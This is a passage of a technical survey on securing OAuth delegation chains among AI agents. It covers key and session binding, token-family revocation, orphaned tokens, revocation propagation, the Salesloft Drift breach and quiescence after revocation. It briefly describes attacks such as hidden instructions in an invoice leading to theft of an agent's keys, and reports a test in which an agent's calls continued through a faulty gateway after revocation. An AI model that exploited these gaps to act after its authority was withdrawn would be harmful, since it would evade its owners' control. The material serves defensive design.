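The client signs once per connection instead of once per request, so the server has no proofs to store and a retry needs no new signature from the application. But the token works with only one certificate. If the payments agent renewed its certificate at 09:25, T2 would stop working and the coordinator would have to request a replacement. The resource server must also be configured in advance to request a certificate, because the handshake takes place before the client sends the token.

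Many companies end TLS connections at a proxy, which passes the certificate details to the service in a request header. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that the proxy must sanitize incoming security headers. Otherwise, an attacker could write the payments agent's certificate into the header without proving possession of the key. Mutual TLS is probably simpler for agents that connect directly to services within one company, especially if the company already manages certificates for them. DPoP is easier to use through proxies because the proof is part of the request.

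### Agents that share a process

Key binding fails when an attacker obtains both the token and the key. Lodderstedt and colleagues give corrupted client software as an example. The risk is greater when agents share a process. Suppose Alice's company runs the research agent and the payments agent in one program, with T2 and both private keys in the same memory. An attacker who can run code in the research agent can read T2 and the payments agent's key, then sign a correct proof. If the payments agent also uses that key to authenticate, the attacker can pass all nine steps of the checklist.

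Hidden instructions in an invoice do not necessarily give an attacker this much control. If the research agent can only search and read invoices, it probably cannot reach the key, but it could with a tool that runs code or reads arbitrary files in the shared environment.

A hardware security module can prevent the attacker from copying the key, but the compromised program can still request signatures from it. Fett and colleagues note that the attacker can then create proofs while the client is online and use them from another device. The attacker can also give proofs future dates and save them for later. To prevent this, the server can require each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value it supplies. Even without nonces, the ath claim ties each saved proof to an existing token, so a proof for T2 would be useless after 10:00.

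It is safer to run the agents in separate processes under separate system accounts, each with access only to its own key. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a draft that applies DPoP to chains of tokens signed by agents, also recommends signing interfaces that accept only specific kinds of input. An interface that signs anything on request is almost as useful to an attacker as the key.

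Li and colleagues also recommend a different key for each token. In their format, a derived token contains no parent identifier, so it can be valid under any parent that is bound to the signer's key and has enough authority. If the research agent used one key for both of Alice's jobs, the summariser could present T3 under U1 instead of T1. A DPoP proof covers the whole chain, so an outsider can't make this change to a captured request, but the summariser could sign a new proof for the altered chain. With separate keys for T1 and U1, T3 would be valid only under T1.

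### Session binding in HDP

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) ties a token to a session instead of a key (Dalugoda, 2026). The token records a person's authorization, and agents add a signed entry to it for each delegation. Before creating the token, the issuer agrees on a session identifier with the software that runs the agents. A recipient then makes seven checks offline, and the last compares the token's session identifier with the current session. The token also has a unique token_id, but none of the checks tests whether it has been used before.

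If each of Alice's jobs had its own session, a token from the first job would fail in the second. The aud and may_act checks do not distinguish between the two jobs, and the recipient can check the session without a replay store or a network connection. But the theft at 09:20 took place within one job. The research agent and the payments agent would share a session, so the session check would not detect a copied token.

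Dalugoda acknowledges that a stolen token still works within its original session until it expires, after 24 hours by default, and suggests lifetimes of minutes for applications that need more security. The recipient also has to get the current session identifier from a trusted source, because an attacker could put the right identifier in the incoming request.

HDP's signatures do not fill this gap. Version 0.1 signs every entry with the issuer's key, so a valid entry does not prove that a particular agent made it. Dalugoda plans to add keys for individual agents in version 0.2. Until then, a company could use HDP's session check to keep Alice's jobs separate and DPoP or mutual TLS to stop agents within a job from using one another's tokens.

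## Revoking a whole token family

T4 still works when the authorization server discovers that someone has reused T2, so the server has to revoke T4 and decide how many of Alice's other tokens to revoke with it. The practice of revoking related tokens together began with refresh tokens.

### Refresh token rotation

Under rotation, reuse of an old refresh token suggests that somebody has copied it. Hardt described rotation in 2012 and noted that such reuse would alert the server to a breach, but did not specify what the server should do next. RFC 9700, the 2025 best-practice document by Lodderstedt and colleagues, adds that the server revokes the active refresh token, whether the thief or the real client holds it.

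To find the active token, the server needs a record of how that token relates to the old one. RFC 9700 suggests encoding the grant in each refresh token and protecting the token against changes, for example with a signature. The server can then find every refresh token that came from the same grant. All tokens that descend from one grant form a token family.

Django OAuth Toolkit is a Python library for running an authorization server. Its *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* describes a setting, REFRESH_TOKEN_REUSE_PROTECTION, that revokes the whole family when someone replays a refresh token. Suppose a client has exchanged R1 for R2, and R2 for R3. The server revokes the family immediately if R1 reappears. R2 may reappear only because the client lost the response that contained R3, so an administrator can set a grace period, zero by default, during which the server accepts R2 again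 and returns the token it has already issued. A thief who replays R2 within that period would presumably receive a working token too.

Rotation is on by default in the library, but reuse protection is off by default until version 4.0. Before that version, a site that keeps the defaults will refuse a replayed token, but the other tokens in the family still work.

Lost responses have made some specification authors wary of rotation. FAPI, a stricter OAuth profile designed for banks and similar services, allows rotation only if a client that never received or stored its new token can retry with the old one, so the server has to tolerate some reuse. Tonge, in *Refresh token clause readability*, records a reader's complaint that this clause was hard to follow.

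### Access tokens from the same grant

Revoking a refresh token does not necessarily invalidate the access tokens obtained with it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that a client can use to revoke a token. If the client revokes a refresh token, the server should also invalidate all access tokens from the same grant, provided it supports revoking access tokens, which the standard recommends but does not require. If the client revokes an access token, the server may revoke the refresh token too.

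Hardt's standard has a broader rule for authorization codes, the short-lived codes that clients exchange for their first tokens. If a client presents a code twice, the server must refuse the second request and should, when possible, revoke every token it has issued from that code. Heenan, in *query over certification test for access tokens being revoked*, explains that the FAPI certification tests replay a code and check whether the first access token still works. If it does, the server receives only a warning, so it can still be certified without revoking the token.

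Neither standard has specific rules for token exchange, where access tokens descend from other access tokens. RFC 7009 leaves the revocation of related tokens to each server's policy. Its revocation request would not help much either, because a client must include the token and can revoke only tokens that the server issued to it. The coordinator could revoke T1 and T2, which it requested, but not T3, which the research agent requested. No honest agent could revoke T4, because none has a copy of it. The authorization server therefore has to find and revoke the family itself, using its record of each token's parent.

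### Finding the tokens in a tree

With rotation, one client holds a sequence of refresh tokens, and only the latest is active. But Alice's token family is a tree that spans several clients. T0 stays active after the coordinator has derived T1 and T2 from it, so a revocation that one agent triggers can interrupt agents that did nothing wrong. The server has three ways to find the tokens to revoke.

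The server can give the whole family a shared identifier. When it issues T0, it creates a family record. It stores that record's identifier in the entries for T0 and every token derived from T0. To revoke the family, the server marks the family record as revoked. Later checks read the token's entry and then the family record. This method is quick, but it cannot revoke T2's branch alone.

The server can mark only T2 as revoked and check the parent links each time a token is used. When someone later presents T4, the server looks up T4, then T2, then T0, and refuses the request if any of them is revoked. This revokes all of T2's descendants immediately, including any that the server did not know about when it marked T2, but checks take longer as the chain grows.

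The server can instead walk down from the revoked token. It marks T2, finds and marks its children, and continues until it has reached every descendant. Later checks need only one lookup. However, an exchange in progress could add a child just after the walk has passed its parent, so the server must lock the parent's record during both the exchange and the walk.

The costs differ more in a larger family, such as the earlier example of 155 derived tokens in three generations:

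| Method | Records to change to revoke the family | Records to read per check | Can revoke one branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared family identifier | 1 | 2 | no |
| Walk up | 1 | up to 4 | yes |
| Walk down | 156 | 1 | yes |

Checks are much more frequent than revocations, so walking down the chain to revoke each descendant token is usually worth the extra work. Alice's company could combine the walk with a family identifier, using the walk to revoke a branch and the identifier to revoke the whole family at once. Each check would then read two records.

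*xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) reports on a production identity service that revokes agents as a tree. When someone deletes an agent, the service revokes every agent below it, along with their API keys, the credentials those agents use to sign in. The tree links agents rather than individual tokens, and the published timings do not cover revocation.

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) sets deadlines for the walk. The server must invalidate the named token within one second and all its descendants within five. It must also write the revocation to an audit log and return the number of invalidated tokens in a revoked_count field. That count could help detect misuse. If the payments agent had not yet exchanged T2 successfully, a count that included T4 would show that somebody else had.

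The draft criticises existing standards for lacking cascading revocation in under a second, but its own limit is five seconds. An attacker with T4 could make many payments in that time. With a walk up the chain, T4 would be refused as soon as the server had marked T2 as revoked.

Sweeney also recommends a maximum depth of five, partly to keep cascades manageable. Even with that limit, a family in which each token has five children would contain 3,905 derived tokens after five generations, so the server also needs to limit the number of children per token.

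### Revoking T2's branch or the whole family

If the server allows only one exchange of T2, it detects the attacker's 09:20 exchange at 09:30, when the payments agent presents the same token. It can then revoke T2 and its descendants, or everything that came from Alice's grant:

| Token | Holder | After revoking T2's branch | After revoking the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | coordinator | active | revoked |
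| T1 | research agent | active | revoked |
| T2 | payments agent, copied by the attacker | revoked | revoked |
| T3 | summariser | active | revoked |
| T4 | attacker | revoked | revoked |

Revoking the branch interrupts little work. The summariser can continue reading invoices, and the coordinator can use T0 to get a replacement for T2 without any action from Alice, if the server allows T0 one more exchange.

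But the attacker still controls the research agent, which still has T1 and access to the shared log. If the payments agent logs its next request in full, the attacker can copy the replacement token too. The server's record of T4 lists the payments agent, so it gives no sign that the research agent is compromised.

Revoking the family also revokes T1, so work stops until Alice approves a new grant. Revocation only pauses the attack, which gives the company time to repair the log and the research agent. If the coordinator delegates to the research agent under a new grant while it is still compromised, the attacker can start again.

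Branch revocation is right when the company knows how a token leaked and that the leak did not expose tokens elsewhere in the tree. If T3 appeared in an error message that only the invoice service's staff could see, revoking T3 would be enough. The leak would not expose T1, because nobody can reconstruct a parent token from its child. Family revocation is right when the source of the leak is unknown and the tokens carry serious authority, when the reused token is T0 itself, or when Alice withdraws her permission.

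At 09:30 the company does not know how T2 leaked, and T2 can create payments, so leaving the rest of the family active would be risky. Instead of revoking the whole family, the company could permanently revoke T2 and T4 and suspend T0, T1 and T3 while somebody examines the logs. Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, requires services to refuse suspended tokens as well as revoked ones. If the three suspended tokens turned out to be safe, the server could restore them without asking Alice again. The investigation would have to be quick, because all three expire at 10:00.

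Revocation is also useful in ordinary work. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a coordinator that plans a holiday with help from a flight agent and a hotel agent. If the user changes the plan, the coordinator revokes those agents' tokens and issues new ones with different limits. Once the user approves the bookings, the coordinator replaces tokens that only permit holding seats and rooms with tokens that permit spending money. The user can also stop everything by revoking the coordinator's token. A company that uses revocation this way will run the branch procedure often, so the procedure is less likely to fail during an incident.

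### Revocation as a means of disruption

If the server revokes whole families automatically, an attacker can stop legitimate work by triggering a revocation. The compromised research agent could exchange its own T1 more often than the server allows. If the server treated this as a sign of theft and revoked the family, the company's payments would stop, even though the agent can only read invoices. The attacker could repeat this after every new grant.

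RFC 7009 says malicious revocation does little harm, because an attacker who has a client's credentials and token could do much more damage by using the token than by revoking it. This is convincing for a client that holds its own grant, but less so for a tree. The research agent requested T3, so it may ask the server to revoke T3. RFC 7009 allows the server to extend the revocation to related tokens and the underlying grant. If the server does this, the agent could end Alice's entire job, including payments it never had any authority over.

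When an agent misuses a token or asks the server to revoke it, the safest default is to revoke only that token and its descendants. The server then alerts a person, who decides whether to suspend or revoke the rest of the family. This way, the agent can disrupt only the work that depended on its own authority. The server should also limit how often each client can trigger a revocation, because a single request may require changes to many records.

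Requests that fail an earlier check need a separate rule. If the research agent presents T2 in its own name, the aud check fails and the server can infer that T2 has leaked. If T2 is a bearer token, the server should revoke that token's branch, even though this interrupts the payments agent until the coordinator obtains a replacement. If the server has tied T2 to the payments agent's key, it can leave T2 active while the company investigates the research agent.

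### Agents with two independent grants

The research agent also holds U1, from the second job, which Alice gave the coordinator at 09:05. U1 belongs to a different family, so revoking T0's family does not affect it. That is the right result if Alice has merely cancelled the first job. But if the company knows that an attacker controls the agent, it needs to revoke everything the agent holds, across all families, because the attacker has U1 as well. xChk does this when someone deletes an agent.

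Revoking by agent can also stop too much. Suppose the summariser works for an audit agent as well, under a separate grant from Alice's manager:

```
Alice   → coordinator → research agent → summariser
Manager → audit agent ─────────────────→ summariser
```

The coordinator now withdraws its delegation to the research agent. If the system disables every agent below that point, the summariser can no longer work for the audit agent, although nobody has withdrawn the manager's grant.

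Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that avoids this. They treat agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an edge from one agent to another. The company revokes an edge, and an agent stays active as long as at least one unrevoked path leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as Alice or her manager. If G is the graph and e the withdrawn edge, the agents to disable are:

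```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
```

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have a path from a starting point, and the backslash means "without". Before the withdrawal, the set contains the coordinator, the research agent, the audit agent and the summariser. Removing the edge from the coordinator to the research agent takes only the research agent out of the set, so the server disables only that agent.

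The study tested the rule on LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. It ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which gave 500 traces with 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from several parents. The researchers then selected 320 cases in which they withdrew one delegation from an agent that had another valid parent. In all 320, VERA kept the agent active, while a cascade that disabled everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it.

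Those two scores follow from the definitions, because the study measures success by the same rule that VERA applies. The cascade disabled exactly the right agents in only 35.7% of 1,960 withdrawals, which is more informative, but the researchers designed these workflows themselves. Of the 47 graphs they also extracted from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, 31 contained an agent or step with several parents. Those graphs show the order in which a program can run its steps, which may differ from how it delegates authority. Shared agents are probably common enough for designers to plan for them, but the study does not establish how common they are in production.

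A server can also leave an agent active by mistake when it revokes several delegations together. Suppose the company withdraws both delegations to the summariser, one from the research agent and one from the audit agent. If the server checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph, it finds a surviving path both times and leaves the summariser active. It has to remove both edges before it calculates which agents remain active. In random graphs, treating withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of sampled batches. Processing withdrawals one after another also works if the server updates the graph after each one.

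VERA's rule assumes that each parent's permission is enough on its own. If company policy requires two parents to approve an agent jointly, withdrawing either approval should stop the agent. The rule is also unsuitable when the agent itself is compromised, because another valid path would keep it running.

An agent can stay active after one of its tokens is revoked. The summariser may continue to work for the audit agent, but T3 carries Alice's authority and must stop working along with T1. In Alice's company, every token has exactly one parent, so revoking T1 and all its descendants revokes T3 but not the token that came through the audit agent. The company would need VERA's rule only if it recorded permissions by agent, or if one token could combine authority from several parents.

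The study also tested revocation that stops at the boundary of one organisation. This limited revocation missed agents in all 880 of the 1,960 withdrawals that should have disabled an agent run by another organisation. VERA can give other organisations signed evidence of which agents to disable, so they do not have to query a central server. For a graph of 2,000 agents, calculating the result took about 2 milliseconds and verifying the evidence took about 464. A recipient spends this time when it receives a revocation, not at every request. VERA leaves delivery of the evidence to other systems.

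### Telling resource servers about a revocation

The payments API can still accept T4 after the authorization server marks it as revoked, because the API can verify T4's signature without contacting the server, and the signature stays valid. A refresh token does not have this problem, because clients present it only to the authorization server that revoked it.

The most direct solution is introspection, in which the API checks with the authorization server whether a token is still active. If the API does this for every request, it rejects T4 as soon as the server has revoked it. However, each request then takes longer, and payments stop if the authorization server is unavailable. Subramanian and Sengupta consider these drawbacks acceptable in most cases. The API could reduce the load by caching each result for a minute, but T4 might then work for up to a minute after the server revokes it.

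With a status list, the authorization server publishes a signed list of token statuses, and each token contains its position in the list. The API keeps a copy and checks it locally. In Coetzee's draft, the API must never download the list while a request is waiting, and it must refuse the request if its copy is missing or out of date. A revocation therefore takes effect only when the API next updates its copy, and if the list server is down long enough for that copy to go out of date, the API refuses legitimate requests too.

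Coetzee requires the service to check the status of every token in the chain that has a status entry. Because the service receives the whole chain, marking T2 as revoked would be enough to stop a token derived from it. The payments API in the running example receives only T4, so the authorization server would have to find T4 and mark it separately. The status entry is also optional in the draft, and a service cannot check the status of tokens that lack one.

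The authorization server can instead push a message to the API when it revokes T4. In 2013, RFC 7009 described such messages as a possible but unstandardised way to revoke tokens immediately. They usually arrive within seconds, but the server must keep track of which services might accept the token and resend any message that a service does not acknowledge. The IETF draft *Global Token Revocation* (2026) defines a pushed command that names a user. The authorization server that receives it must revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and should invalidate all of their access tokens. This suits a case where a user's account has been stolen. If the company used it because T2 had leaked, the command would also stop Alice's second job, and the authorization server would still have to notify the payments API.

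Short token lifetimes make it less important to notify anyone of a revocation. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that last about five minutes and that agents must then renew. Renewal fails after a revocation, but a token renewed at 09:28 would still work until 09:33 if the server revoked it at 09:30. A family of 155 derived tokens would need about 1,860 renewals an hour if every agent kept its token active. The server also has to check the token's ancestors at each renewal, or an agent could keep renewing T4 after the server revoked T2.

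The same proposal includes two other options. A service can follow each token's reference to its parent and check every ancestor itself. This is the walk up described earlier, but each step may require a network request. Or the service can use a cryptographic accumulator, a short published value that represents the whole set of valid tokens. Each token includes a witness, which is data that proves the token belongs to the set. When the server removes a token, it publishes a new value, and that token's witness no longer matches. The service needs only the current value, not a list of tokens. But the cryptography is complex, and in many designs the holders of the remaining tokens have to update their witnesses as the set changes. The proposal reports no measurements for any of these options.

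| Method | When the API stops accepting T4 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection at every request | at the next request | a network call each time |
| Status list updated every five minutes | within about five minutes | every service must keep a current copy |
| Pushed message | on arrival, usually within seconds | tracking recipients and resending |
| Five-minute tokens | within five minutes | frequent renewals |
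| Accumulator | when the API fetches the new value | complex cryptography and witness updates |

Sweeney avoids most of this problem by not letting agents call the resource server directly. An agent sends its token to a delegation server, which calls the API for the agent using a credential the agent never sees. The delegation server checks every request itself, so it can meet deadlines of one and five seconds without notifying any other server. The draft also describes a planned option in which agents present tokens directly to services that support the protocol. Those services would again need a way to learn about revocations.

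Alice's company can use different methods for different services. The payments API handles relatively few requests, and wrongly approving one can cost a lot, so it should use introspection each time and refuse payments when it gets no answer. The invoice service handles many more requests and could use a status list or five-minute tokens. An attacker might then read invoices for a few minutes after a revocation, which the company may accept in return for faster and more reliable service.

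## Finding and limiting orphaned tokens

An orphaned token is a derived token that a service still accepts after its parent or the original grant is revoked. For example, T4 becomes orphaned if the authorization server revokes T2 but the payments API still accepts T4. This usually happens by accident, but some systems also deliberately issue tokens that never had a parent.

### Parentless tokens in Vault

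Vault, which companies use to store passwords and other secrets, uses the term "orphan tokens" for tokens that are deliberately independent. "Parentless" describes them better, because they have no parent token that was revoked.

When the holder of a Vault token creates another, the new token normally becomes a child of the old one. Revoking a token also revokes its children, their children and the temporary credentials Vault issued through them. HashiCorp's *Tokens* explains that otherwise a user could escape revocation by creating an endless tree of child tokens. But revoking the children is sometimes unwanted. A nightly backup, for example, should not stop because the administrator who set it up has left the company.

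A parentless token can come about in four ways:

- A user with the right permission calls a special endpoint, create-orphan.
- A highly privileged user creates a token with the option no_parent set to true.
- A user creates a token through a role that an administrator has configured to produce parentless tokens.
- Somebody logs in by any ordinary method, such as a company directory, instead of using an existing token.

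An administrator can also orphan existing child tokens. By default, the command described in HashiCorp's *token revoke* revokes a parent token and its children. With the option -mode=orphan, which carries HashiCorp's warning "Use with caution!", the command revokes only the parent and the children keep working. Only the immediate children become orphans, and their own children stay attached to them.

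| Token in Vault | What happens when somebody revokes its parent |
|---|---|
| ordinary child token | Vault revokes it too |
| child "batch" token, which Vault does not store | it stops working |
| child of a token revoked with -mode=orphan | it continues as a parentless token |
| parentless token | nothing, because it has no parent |

If Alice's server had a similar option and somebody used it on T1, T3 would be orphaned but could still be used to read invoices. T3's status alone would not show whether this was deliberate or accidental, so the server should record who used the option and why.

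Parentless tokens still need an end date and a way to revoke them. Vault limits most tokens to 32 days by default, and an administrator can set a fixed maximum for a particular token. The exceptions are some root tokens, which have unlimited power and may never expire, and periodic tokens, which last as long as their holder keeps renewing them. According to HashiCorp's *Token auth method (API)*, an administrator can revoke all tokens created through one role at once, which partly makes up for not being able to revoke them through a parent.

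### Why exchanged tokens outlive their parents

In Vault, a child token outlives its parent only if somebody requests it, but OAuth token exchange has the opposite default. Section 2.1 of RFC 8693 states that an exchange "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". Extending T2, for example, does not extend T4. Jones and colleagues accept that passing on revocations may be desirable, but they say it is not a general property of the protocol and depends on the implementation, the type of token or the deployment. A server can therefore revoke T2, leave T4 active and still comply with the RFC, so a company that wants T4 to stop working too has to do extra work.

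The RFC's choice is understandable because the RFC also covers exchanges of tokens issued by other organisations, and a server may never be notified that one of those tokens has been revoked. But the choice is a poor fit for Alice's company, where a single server issues every token and could easily keep the link.

Recording each token's parent lets the server find T4 and mark it as revoked, but a payments API that verifies tokens locally will still accept T4 until 10:00.

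Chhaya pointed out in February 2026 that agents further down a chain still have working tokens after the user withdraws consent. Lombardo agreed in March but replied that OAuth servers already have several ways to check for revocation, including introspection, status lists and the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard for sending security events between systems.

All of these can be slow if services cache what they receive. In comments on the AI-Auth draft, Sweeney says Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation can have delays of up to 15 minutes for revocation events and up to a day for policy changes. OpenFGA, an authorization engine that stores permissions as a graph, may keep allowing revoked access in its default mode until a cache entry expires. A stricter mode bypasses the cache but is considerably slower.

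### When a service receives a revocation but does not enforce it

A revocation can also arrive and have no effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, using 16 cloud machines and Keycloak, a widely used identity server, with its experimental support for the Shared Signals Framework. Eight gateways used cached permissions to check agents' tool calls. When a session ended, Keycloak sent a signed message to two receivers, each of which had to pass it on to four of the gateways.

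The researchers then blocked only the path between one receiver and its gateways. The receiver still accepted and stored the message, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery. But the four gateways behind it let through all 112 calls sent to them, out of 225 across the whole system, and each call wrote a file or a database row. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a separately built set of machines. After the researchers removed the block and the gateways received the message, no call got through.

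Just under half of the calls got through because, by design, the fault cut off four of the eight gateways. This share does not measure how often such faults happen. More usefully, the result shows that a sender can have proof of delivery while half the system does not apply the revocation.

The study also tested an AI agent that chose its own calls. With the fault in place, the gateways allowed 344 calls after the revocation, which led to 145 changes to files or databases. Without the fault, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent attempted.

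The study therefore divides a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | the issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | the sender has queued a message about it |
| C2 | the receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | the receiver has stored it |
| C4 | every gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the calls |
| C5 | no forbidden change has occurred during a set period of observation |

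In an audit of eight cases, revocation was wrongly judged complete in seven when checks stopped at C3 and in five when they stopped at C4. A gateway's confirmation is not enough alone, because it can arrive after a call has done damage. Checking all the stages produced no false results. However, this check covers only the gateways and calls listed in advance, so it cannot detect a gateway left off the list.

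At Alice's company, the authorization server should report T4 as dealt with only after the payments API confirms that it refuses the token, rather than when the API acknowledges the message. Somebody should also check the API's payment records for the minutes before it began refusing T4.

### Refresh after revocation

Suppose the server had returned a refresh token with T4. If the server later revoked T4 but not the refresh token, the attacker could present the refresh token at 09:35 and receive a new access token. With a normal lifetime of 60 minutes and no expiry cap, the new token would work until 10:35, and the attacker could then repeat the process.

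Chhaya calls this "a quiet backdoor". A refresh request does not include the subject token or the actor token, so the server does not repeat the checks it made during the exchange unless somebody has programmed it to. Chhaya proposed recommending that the server recheck the delegation at each refresh, including whether the consents above it are still active.

Lombardo replied that such refresh tokens should be unusual, since under section 2.2.1 of RFC 8693 a server will typically not issue one when a client exchanges one temporary credential for another. Lombardo read this as advice against the practice and left the decision to each server. Lombardo also cited the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), an IETF draft for carrying a user's identity from one organisation's server to another's. Under the draft, the receiving server should not return a refresh token. When the access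 token expires, the client presents its original grant again. If that has expired too, the client must get a new one from the user's own identity provider.

Servers don't usually issue a refresh token in a token exchange, but RFC 8693 allows a dangerous exception. A server can issue one when the client needs access "even when the original credential is no longer valid", for example because the user has gone offline. Because this refresh token is meant to outlive its parent, the server has to check whether the parent expired or was revoked, and should allow a refresh only if it merely expired.

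Alice's company could issue no refresh tokens in exchanges, since its agents can request new tokens from the coordinator. If it needs refresh tokens, it should enter each one in the parent table and check every ancestor at each refresh. Tying the refresh token to a key helps against theft but doesn't replace this check, because an agent whose permission Alice has withdrawn still has its key.

### Other organisations and offline verifiers

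A token is harder to revoke once a chain leaves the company. Suppose the invoice service belongs to a supplier with its own authorization server. The summariser presents T3 to that server, which signs and returns a new token, S1. When Alice's company revokes T3, its server has no record of S1 and cannot revoke it. The supplier's server may have recorded T3 as the parent, but it still needs to be notified of the revocation. Sweeney notes that no standard specifies how to delegate between agents that log in through different identity providers, and lists the lack of a standard for passing on revocations as a separate gap.

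ID-JAG reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. If the supplier follows the draft, S1 comes without a refresh token, so the summariser eventually has to return to its own company's server, which can refuse. S1 still works until then, so the two companies should agree on a short lifetime for tokens like S1, and preferably on a way to send each other revocations.

A verifier with no network connection cannot receive revocations. Vault addresses this by limiting where its batch tokens work. These tokens contain everything needed to verify them, so several connected Vault installations can accept the same one, but only if it has no parent. Otherwise, the other installations could not confirm that the parent is still valid. A parentless batch token has a fixed lifetime that nobody can extend or cut short, so an administrator who needs offline use has to choose a token that nobody can revoke.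 A designer of offline delegation chains could reasonably require the same explicit choice, instead of issuing a token that appears to depend on a parent the verifier cannot check.

### How long T4 survives

The time for which a service accepts a revoked token has a simple upper limit:

```
exposure = min(time until expiry, delay before the service applies the revocation)
```

Suppose the server detects the theft immediately and revokes T4 at 09:20, the same minute it issued the token. T4 expires at 10:00. The table shows the longest the payments API could keep accepting T4 after it is revoked, and how many payments an attacker could make in that time at one every five seconds.

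| How the API checks T4 | Exposure if revoked at 09:20 | Possible payments | Total life of T4 if revoked at 09:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| signature and expiry only | 40 minutes | 480 | 40 minutes |
| status list, refreshed every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 | 15 minutes |
| introspection, cached for 60 seconds | 1 minute | 12 | 11 minutes |

The last column uses the more realistic case in which the server discovers the theft only when the payments agent presents T2 at 09:30. Most of T4's life then falls in the ten minutes before the discovery. Moving from a status list to introspection shortens that life by four minutes, but refusing the exchange would have prevented the remaining eleven as well.

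These limits assume that the server publishes each revocation immediately. If the server rebuilds the status list every five minutes and the API downloads it every five minutes, a revocation can take up to ten minutes to reach the API. If the API keeps using an old list when a download fails, the limit goes back to 40 minutes.

Expiry matters most when everything else fails. With local verification, a token that lasts 90 days could survive its revocation by almost 90 days.

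### The Salesloft Drift breach

A theft of OAuth tokens in August 2025 shows what can happen when stolen tokens stay valid for days. Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including an AI chat agent called Drift. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's threat intelligence group and Google's subsidiary Mandiant report that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

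ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* (2025) traces the attack further back, to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The attackers had access to the account between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens there.

The attacker used the stolen tokens directly, so checking parent tokens would not have stopped the breach. None of these accounts describes a token exchange, a derived token or a false actor, so the breach is not an example of a replayed delegation chain. The stolen tokens were not orphaned either, because nobody had revoked them yet.

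The Drift incident is better evidence about long-lived tokens. At least twelve days passed between the first known misuse and the revocation, and during that time either the tokens stayed valid or the attacker could renew them. Shorter-lived access tokens alone might not have helped much, since Drift also held refresh tokens. Sweeney writes that the tokens were months old and still valid because there was no revocation process. But Larsen and colleagues do not give the tokens' ages, and Salesloft and Salesforce were able to revoke the tokens en masse on 20 August, once they knew about the misuse.

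The response also shows how hard it is to find every token. At first, Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The investigators then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens separately.

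Revoking Drift's tokens could not undo the theft either. The attacker searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Those credentials had no parent link to Drift's tokens, so their owners had to find and replace them one by one.

### Jobs that finish after revocation

Even revoking every token immediately may not stop everything an attacker has started. Suppose the attacker uses T4 at 09:25 to schedule a payment for the API's 09:45 batch. The API checks T4, accepts the request and queues the payment. At 09:30 the company revokes the whole token family, and every service refuses its tokens from then on. The API still makes the payment at 09:45 because it checked the attacker's authority only when it accepted the request.

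*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a stricter counterexample. A worker program serves two independent grants, A and B. A task under grant A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The company then successfully cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the local process exit, but the worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting down the worker would prevent this but also stop legitimate work under grant B.

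Cancelling a task is weak evidence that it has stopped, because agent protocols treat cancellation as a request. Zhu and Wang note this for both the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to one another. Neither protocol could guarantee that a task will stop, since an outside service may already have passed the point where it can.

The paper's goal is what it calls root-scoped quiescence, where the "root" is the original grant. A withdrawn grant is quiescent when it can no longer cause any new protected action and the company has accounted for everything it caused before that point. Applied to Alice's grant, the protocol works roughly as follows:

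1. The authorization server permanently retires the grant and stops issuing tokens under it.
2. Each service installs a fence at the last point where it can still refuse an action. After that, it refuses anything that depends on the retired grant, including jobs already in its queue.
3. Each service writes a receipt for every relevant action that it accepted before its fence was in place.
4. The services match every message that one of them sent with a record of what happened to it at the other end. Otherwise two services could both report empty queues while a message was travelling between them.
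5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports and declares the grant quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

If information is missing, the verifier returns "indeterminate", never "quiescent", however long it waits. A shared worker may continue a task only if the server switches that task, in a single step, to another current permission that is sufficient without the retired grant. This is stricter than checking for a surviving path between agents, because the switch must specify the exact remaining operation and cannot widen it.

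If the API checks the fence when it runs the 09:45 batch, it refuses the payment queued at 09:25. If it treats a queued payment as final and doesn't check again, the payment goes through. The protocol then requires a receipt for the payment but does not reverse it.

#### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases, and all 17 had the outcome that they had registered. Seven of the cases involved an action that was already scheduled when the shutdown began:

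| Shutdown method | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
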